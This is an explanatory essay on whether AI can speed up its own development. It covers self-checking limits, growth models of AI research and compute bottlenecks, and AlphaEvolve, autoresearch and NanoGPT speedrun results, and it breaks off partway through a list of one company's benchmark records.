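A model that checks its own work can easily miss its mistakes, because it is relying on the same knowledge that produced them. Chen and colleagues sum up the evidence as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". They cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. After a single verification step in the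 third round, their revisions began adding new information again.

They also cite SkillsBench, which tests the procedure documents that agents load before a task. Human-written procedures raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, while model-written ones brought no measurable gain. But more information isn't always enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that models routinely fail to correct errors even when shown where they are.

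The danger is greater when a model trains on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues, as discussed by Chen and colleagues, found that models repeatedly trained this way lose the rarer parts of the original data and degenerate. Zenil argues that a model must decline if the share of information it gets from outside shrinks to zero. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would be vulnerable.

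Those results apply to loops with almost no outside information, and practical systems can use more. Chen and colleagues accept this, and note that nobody has established how little is enough. The Mirror Loop result suggests that a small amount can help a lot, at least when a model is revising its answers.

Outside information can also come from compilers, test suites and proof checkers, which are separate from the model and can check new work for as long as someone pays to run them. Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and benchmarks, trained judges, and the model's own confidence. They observe that stronger self-improvement goes with more reliable signals, though they call this a pattern in the papers and not a measured law.

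A self-improvement loop needs outside information, but in much of AI development an agent can get it by training a model and measuring how well it does. The need for this information therefore implies that someone has to pay for experiments, not that the information will run out.

### The comparison with mathematics

Recent results in mathematics weaken the stronger claim, made by some sceptics, that language models only recombine what people have already written. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, such models couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

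In October, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most proved or disproved a general statement, so the model was doing much more than searching for counterexamples.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a proof should need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account, in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, with Alpöge guiding the work at first and Claude far ahead near the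 end. If that counts as recombination, recombination was enough to prove the hypothesis.

However, mathematics has a far better evaluator than most AI research. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

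OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it, and a checker like this can reject bad proofs among the rest without taking up a mathematician's time. But only 42% of the released results came with a complete Lean proof, and someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. A researcher with 4,000 ideas for training a larger model has no comparable checker. Each idea needs an experiment, the results are noisy, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

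In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. Much of AI development does have clear tests, such as whether a training program runs faster, but choosing a research direction doesn't, and in OpenAI's case people chose the problems. Understanding AI says that the Riemann proof may foreshadow faster AI progress, but also that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

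### A series of bounded loops

Chen and colleagues conclude that three things still limit open-ended self-improvement: the need for outside information, the tendency of closed loops to collapse, and compute, though the economic evidence on compute is mixed. They suggest that mature systems may look "less like unboundedly ascending intelligence and more like maturing methodology", with a growing set of tested procedures around a model that improves much more slowly.

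*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, September 2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, have become better at producing later ones. But it concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". This conclusion is based on missing evidence, so it leaves open whether self-improvement has a limit.

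Some of the formal limits are too loose to settle whether today's loops are bounded in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of internal revision can take a system beyond its current class of computation. This rules out one kind of unlimited improvement, but a system could become far better at AI research without leaving its class.

Chen and colleagues also accept that none of these results limits what bounded loops can achieve under human direction, which is the arrangement in Anthropic's conservative case. When one loop levels off, a company can choose a harder benchmark, switch to a newer model and start another. Suppose three successive loops cost the same and each loop's gain halves every round, but their first-round gains are 10, 12 and 14.4 points. Their total gains approach 20, 24 and 28.8 points, so progress compounds by 20%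 from one loop to the next even though each loop levels off. Evidence that single loops level off therefore can't rule out compounding across loops. Sceptics would also have to show that the cost of each new loop rises faster than AI can bring it down.

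## The case that acceleration depends on compute and on how fast research gets harder

Several quantities determine whether AI can cut the cost of research faster than research gets harder, and economists have a standard model of how they are related. The researchers who apply this model to AI accept that AI already helps to build better AI, but they disagree about whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Most of them admit that the data are too poor to tell.

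Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside resources. This is compounding on the scale of a company or an industry. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee it, despite Good's argument, because useful ideas may become scarce faster than the machines improve.

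### A growth model of AI research

The model goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the AI version, *A* is the level of AI software, which rises when the same hardware yields better results. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the software for training a model as good as GPT-2 became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026. *R* is research input, meaning the people, AI agents and experiments that go into improving the software. The growth rate of *A* is

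g = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra research speeds up progress. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.8, doubling research input makes software improve 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) shows how much harder improvements get as the software gets better. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast, unless research input rises to make up for it.

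Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

A small difference between λ and β has a large effect. With β at 1 and λ at 0.8, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 0.87, so after ten doublings software improves at a quarter of its original rate. With λ at 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.15, and after ten doublings it is four times as high. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 give the same result, so acceleration doesn't require an unusually high λ. In either case, if the first doubling took a year, the second would take about ten and a half months, and an unlimited number of doublings would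 occur in less than eight years in the model. Real software would reach some limit first.

If rounds last equally long and gains are percentages, a λ above β also means that the ratio *r* between successive gains is above 1. If λ equals β, progress continues at a constant rate. Similarly, IFP, a US think tank, noted in a 2026 report that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the current pace. Companies now sustain that pace by adding staff and compute every year, so AI would have to replace a lot of growth in resources before it sped up progress.

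### What past progress suggests

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. AI software seems to have improved by a fairly steady percentage each year while research input grew quickly. For *g* to stay constant, the boost from extra research has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, so λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. If software efficiency and research input both triple every year, the returns are 1, which is the threshold for acceleration.

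Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates and adds a new one, the last in this table.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
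| Language models, mainly efficiency of use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates point to acceleration, but four of the five ranges include values on both sides of 1. The exception is the estimate of 1.89 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Ho and Whitfill don't trust much. They measured research input by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses a technique that draws heavily on computer vision.

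Ho and Whitfill also measured input by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022, which put the returns at about 0.96. This measure omits academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate. Changing how input is measured is therefore enough to change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put more weight on the high estimates. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. The second condition is demanding because experiments need compute, which the simple model ignores.

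### When compute stays fixed

An automated AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If a company has a fixed number of chips for experiments, the value of extra automated researchers depends on how well their thinking can replace experiments.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Ten taxis can carry no more passengers at once with twenty drivers than with ten, so drivers and taxis have an elasticity near zero. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity. When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of one input caps output, however much of the other a company adds.

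Suppose compute and AI labour have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If compute is *K* and labour is *L*, research input is 2KL/(K + L). When both are 1, research input is 1. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour raises research input to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2. Once research input stops growing, progress slows because research keeps getting harder in the growth model.

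The height of the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. A table based on Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows this with the weights kept equal.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

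Economists have estimated that the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make it only about six times faster without more compute. But at 0.83, progress could speed up more than tenfold before a shortage of compute slowed it much.

Compute can also prevent acceleration without imposing a ceiling. When the elasticity is exactly 1, each input matters in proportion to its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. Ten times as much AI labour would then raise research input only 2.2 times, and progress would accelerate only if the returns to research were above 3, instead of above 1. None of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high.

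Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy much more compute per employee. They looked for this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that fixed compute wouldn't stop an explosion if λ were greater than β.

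Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive even as compute has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra AI researchers useless without extra experiments. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

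The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that if that ratio has changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second badly wrong. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say nobody knows whether they do.

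### Doing more with the same chips

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the ceiling is probably much higher than estimates from other industries suggest. One reason is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software also leads labs to make those models more ambitious. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years. The number of possible near-frontier experiments therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can manage without many near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence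 that they can manage without more compute overall, because the compute for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and write more efficient code. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best one. Studies of manufacturing don't capture this effect, because they measure what happens when a firm has more workers, not more talented ones. The ratio of labour to equipment in these studies also typically varied by only a factor of two, so they are a weak basis for predicting what millions of automated researchers would do.

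Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This estimate is well above what the manufacturing figures imply, but it still leaves compute as a serious obstacle.

When compute is scarce, acceleration depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter objected that researchers originally found three of them, including the Transformer, in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute that the largest training runs now use. Both accounts can be true, since an idea may need much more compute to validate than to discover. To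 get around a shortage of compute, AI researchers would have to use small experiments to pick out the next Transformer from many other promising ideas.

Past algorithms may also need growing compute to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company with fixed compute might therefore gain less from its next discoveries than the historical trend implies. However, companies expected to have more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms suited to larger runs. If their compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger runs.

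### The cost of checking candidates

Experiments also use most of the compute in some loops that improve an agent's harness or stored instructions. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) compared five agents that learned from their work with one that never changed. They gave each agent 194 software and terminal tasks, once with each of two language models, and counted every token the models read or wrote.

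Three of the agents tested possible changes by rerunning earlier tasks. This testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens they used for self-improvement. In every comparison, these agents used more tokens on improving themselves than on the tasks, in one case almost four times as many.

A better source of ideas can't do much by itself to reduce the resources each round needs. If checking takes 80% of a round's budget, an AI that used none of the budget to propose changes would save only 20%. It could save more by proposing fewer bad changes, which would leave less to check, or by inventing tests that use fewer resources.

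The simplest learning agent in the study did at least as well as those three. It kept a note of up to 2,048 tokens and revised it after failures, without testing the revisions. On average, it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens than the agents that tested their changes. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it solved 78.7% of the terminal tasks, compared with 77.5% for the best of the three and 69.7% for the agent that never changed.

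The difference between 78.7% and 77.5% is a single task out of 89, which is too small to show that taking notes works better. Still, the extensive, expensive checking brought no visible advantage. This may partly reflect how little time the agents had to benefit from their improvements. On the software tasks, for instance, they had to start learning afresh after every 15 tasks. A company that used an improved agent for millions of tasks could recover a much larger one-off cost. But between 24% and 64% of the improvement cost, depending on the method, went on changes that no later task used, except for the note-taking agent, which had no such waste.

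### How close AI companies are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback in AI development into three links. Research improves software, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before it. Progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1.

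For the first link, they use returns to research of 1. They estimate the second at 6.5 by comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured the third, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Because 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as the researchers estimated in the survey about Mythos Preview, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

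The comparison suggests that AI development hasn't been compounding over this period as a whole, but changing one input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. At ten times, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% observed. Other evidence suggests the threshold could be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research input has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

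An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. At 15% per point, research productivity doubles every five points, or about every four months if models gain 14 to 16 points a year, as Epoch AI and OpenAI estimate. The doubling in Anthropic's informal staff polls over a few months in 2026 would put the feedback close to the threshold, but only if experiments sped up as much as the researchers did. Chan and colleagues similarly say that productivity gains haven't yet been large enough to trigger an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

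Two of the nine economists and researchers behind the calculation, both at METR, called it "very loose" and a first draft in a separate note. They are least certain about the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli uses a different model, in which AI can do only some research tasks and people do the rest. Acceleration requires AI to become efficient enough to supply more and more labour from the same chips, and to take over human tasks quickly enough that the remaining ones don't slow the research. Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

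The higher figure relies on METR's time-horizon trend. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Naam's analysis of everyday research at OpenAI suggests that progress on real tasks is slower than that trend. Even so, the estimate would have to fall by about 70% to drop below 1.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on how fast AI becomes more efficient. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the simulated explosions occur without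 the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

An experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues gives more direct evidence about what extra AI labour achieves. METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train fastest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much later. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so its exact shape is uncertain. If the pattern is typical, running more copies of the same agent adds little, and compounding improvement has to come from better agents.

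All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI companies use the revenue and investment that more capable models bring in to buy more compute. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company below the threshold can therefore accelerate as long as it can afford more hardware. Google DeepMind partly credited extra compute for Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score. Acceleration of this kind would matter just as much to everyone else, but it would depend on money and construction as well as on better AI.

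### Delays between improvements

Even a process above the threshold could take years to look unusual. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number similar to *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. The number is the benefit that an improvement brings to later research, divided by the extra difficulty of the next improvement, counting only benefits that survive testing, review and deployment.

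Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but half of that gain is lost before it reaches the next system, leaving 5%. If the next improvement is 4% harder to find, the reproduction number is 5/4, or 1.25, and the effect grows with each cycle. If it is 6% harder to find, the number is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the effect fades.

The length of a cycle limits how fast the effect can grow. Training runs alone can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model. If an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system and the reproduction number is 1.25, the extra progress can double at most once every 19 months, even with unlimited research effort. At first, this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. A company that spends heavily can also make rapid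 progress with a reproduction number below 1.

The reproduction number can also rise above 1 and then fall as a line of research runs out of good ideas. A new approach could raise it again, so progress might come in bursts. Feedback can matter even if it doesn't compound. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number stays below 1, yet AI reaches a very high level of capability after 74 years instead of 96. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the model, so these times aren't forecasts.

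Studying one company at a time could miss compounding. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would compound alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. The figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their own research can't show this effect.

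### Why experts can't settle it with the same data

At a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. In one picture, AI automates more and more research and overcomes each obstacle. In another, automation goes just as far, but the returns are too low, so progress levels off. These two differ mainly in whether λ exceeds β. Other participants expected AI to be held up by tasks it can't do, which corresponds to a low elasticity of substitution. A fourth group of scenarios doesn't fit the simple model, because further progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

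Each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a basic limitation, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that full automation is near, or that AI is automating the easy tasks first and will soon run out of them. CSET concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

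Better measurements could still narrow the disagreement. CSET recommends tracking how companies divide their research spending, and whether researchers must keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, compute and labour are poor substitutes for each other.

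Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets, then comparing how many useful algorithms they find. This would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's study, in which wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed at once. Separate experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The experiments would be most informative at the scale of the largest models, but only a handful of companies have enough compute for that.

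## Whether code-search agents speed up their own development

A code-search agent uses a language model to rewrite a piece of code repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. Its gains could compound if that code helps train the agent's own model. Each saving would allow more training, which would produce a better model that could find the next saving more easily. Google has already used an agent this way, with a saving of about 1%. Whether such savings compound depends mostly on how fast they shrink and how much a better model improves the search.

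### How the search works

Google DeepMind announced the best-known agent of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how a person first sets the task. The person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

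1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve applies them to the parent to make a new program.
4. The evaluation function scores the new program, often starting with small, easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, where it can become a parent in turn.

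The database also preserves variety, partly by keeping separate populations of programs, because the search could get stuck refining one design if the parent were always the highest scorer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, writes most of the candidate programs, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones.

When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of using the database, the results were clearly worse for the same compute. The search builds on its own discoveries, but the models and the search procedure stay the same during a run. FunSearch, the company's 2023 forerunner to AlphaEvolve, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, needed millions of model responses where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and gained nothing from larger models.

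Writing the evaluation function can take longer than the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer the system towards valid solutions. Cheaper training does little to shorten that work.

### What AlphaEvolve has contributed to AI development

AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to its own development by speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices after cutting them into blocks. The best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve found better rules, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half as a test. Novikov and colleagues report that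 the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days, compared with several months for engineers.

The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Some machines run out of memory while their processors still have room, or the reverse, and the spare capacity goes to waste. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and measurements after its introduction matched the simulator's predictions. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs, as well. Google planned to use the change in an upcoming TPU, but other design tools had independently found the same improvement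 at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was finding it earlier.

Google used the faster kernel to train Gemini, and later versions of AlphaEvolve can run on later Gemini models, so the improvement did feed back into AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that each round of this feedback loop took months.

A year later, Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described much wider use. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria noted in a July 2026 update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*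 (2025).

Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time and no comparison of how well successive versions of AlphaEvolve search. Without figures for the savings from successive rounds run on equal budgets, nobody outside the company can tell whether later rounds produced smaller savings.

The update suggests that the size of a gain depends heavily on the starting code. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had already put years of work into training Gemini efficiently, which probably explains much of the difference between Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1% gain.

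### What repeated 1% savings would add up to

If every round of search cut Gemini's training time by another 1%, and Google used the savings for more training, the same compute would provide (1/0.99)ⁿ times as much training after *n* rounds. Ten rounds would give about 10.6% more training, and doubling the original amount would take about 69 rounds.

If each round took three months, doubling would take about 17 years. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI algorithms as a whole become three times as efficient every year. To match that rate with 1% savings alone, Google would need 109 of them a year.

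So far, this is only steady growth. It would compound if each saving also made the next round of search 1% shorter. The first doubling would then take the same time as 50 rounds of the original length, and the second the same time as 25. Progress would accelerate, but if the first round took three months, the first doubling would still take more than 12 years, so even compounding growth can be too slow to matter much.

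Even these figures are too high, because they are based on savings that never shrink. In practice, two changes may remove the same waste, so the second adds little after the first. Engineers and agents also tend to find the easy savings first. If each saving were a tenth smaller than the one before, an unlimited number of rounds would give about 10.5% more training, roughly as much as ten full-sized rounds.

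But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a better model searches better. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. FunSearch had shown no such benefit from larger models, so this part of the feedback loop is fairly new.

A 1% saving in training hardly strengthens that link, though. Ten rounds of AlphaEvolve, each saving 1%, would allow 10.6% more training. That would add about 0.65 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the relation Cunningham and colleagues estimated between the index and training compute. Frontier models gain 14 to 16 points a year, so this is about two weeks of ordinary progress. If AlphaEvolve searches much better next year, most of the improvement will come from everything else that went into the new Gemini.

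Novikov and colleagues suggest a more powerful route, training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve finds so that the model learns to produce in one attempt what now takes a long search. They proposed this as a next step and reported no results. The calculation also omits the months of engineering time that AlphaEvolve saves, which could be worth more than the 1% if the engineers use that time to find larger improvements.

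The search procedure also affects how well an agent performs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source agents that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared a newer agent with both, using matched settings and budgets, and the newer agent did better on six of nine problems. Improving the search procedure is therefore another way to improve an agent, and some agents do this by rewriting their own code.

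### autoresearch and the race to match GPT-2

Karpathy's *autoresearch* works on much less mature software, where larger gains are possible. In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent running for two days on nanochat, a codebase for training small language models. Fortune reported that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.

The agent searched for changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer one. The test was how long eight GPUs took to train a model that beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 evaluations. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows the record falling from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a drop of 11%. A further round of *autoresearch* cut it to 1.65 hours. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, dates that result to 14 March.

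| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours to beat GPT-2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting record | 3.04 | – |
| 2 February | Lower-precision arithmetic | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 5% |
| 3 March | New training dataset | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | *autoresearch*, first round | 1.80 | 11% |
| 14 March | *autoresearch*, second round | 1.65 | 8% |

The 11% saving is unlikely to be luck. Identical training runs can give quite different scores, and three of the seven runs behind the 3 March record fell short of GPT-2. But the five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, well above the 0.2565 needed.

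Both rounds of *autoresearch* saved more time than the two human changes in February. The largest saving came from a new dataset that a nanochat user recommended, after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The published version of *autoresearch* doesn't let the agent change the data, so the agent couldn't have found this improvement.

The second round saved less than the first, even though the agent had more help. Karpathy said he had told it to look for ideas in another project's codebase, which people had tuned for fast training. The agent proposed changes to the model's architecture as well as new settings, and some of them worked. Two rounds with unknown budgets are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of compounding.

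The search agent also did not run on the improved model, which was about as capable as GPT-2 and far too weak to run the experiments. The changes could speed up the search only if an AI company used them to train a much larger model, and some of them may not work at that scale. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session in which the largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text that a model processes between updates. Karpathy had found a month earlier that larger nanochat models need bigger batches, so the agent's change was probably right for a five-minute run but wrong for a larger model.

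### How far ordinary gains can go

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train NanoGPT fastest, covers a longer period. Contestants use eight GPUs and have to reach a fixed level of accuracy. In an April 2026 note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors over almost two years. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making training 31 times as fast.

The average record made training about 4.6% faster, and together the 77 records made it 31 times as fast. The small models trained in the contest were not used to find the next improvement, so this was a series of ordinary gains rather than self-improvement. Most of the ideas came from outside the contest. By METR's classification, techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Techniques they adapted from existing work made it a further 3 times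 as fast, and their own inventions a further 1.6 times.

AI agents and people shared credit for four of the records. METR judged that none of the four contained a deep idea, but the same was largely true of recent human records, so these four cases don't establish that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

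Some discoveries from the contest do reach large models. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with the contest's best-known invention, a training method called Muon. A person invented Muon, but an agent's discovery could spread the same way if it also worked at that scale.

### Recursive's benchmark results

The company Recursive built an automated research system that follows many lines of experiments at once and combines the promising ones. In a June 2026 post, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company reported new records on three benchmarks.

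- **Karpathy's *autoresearch* task.** The previous best came from a project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked together. Recursive lowered the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. Its version reached the level of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best.
- **The NanoGPT speedrun.** Training time fell from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a saving of 2.8%.
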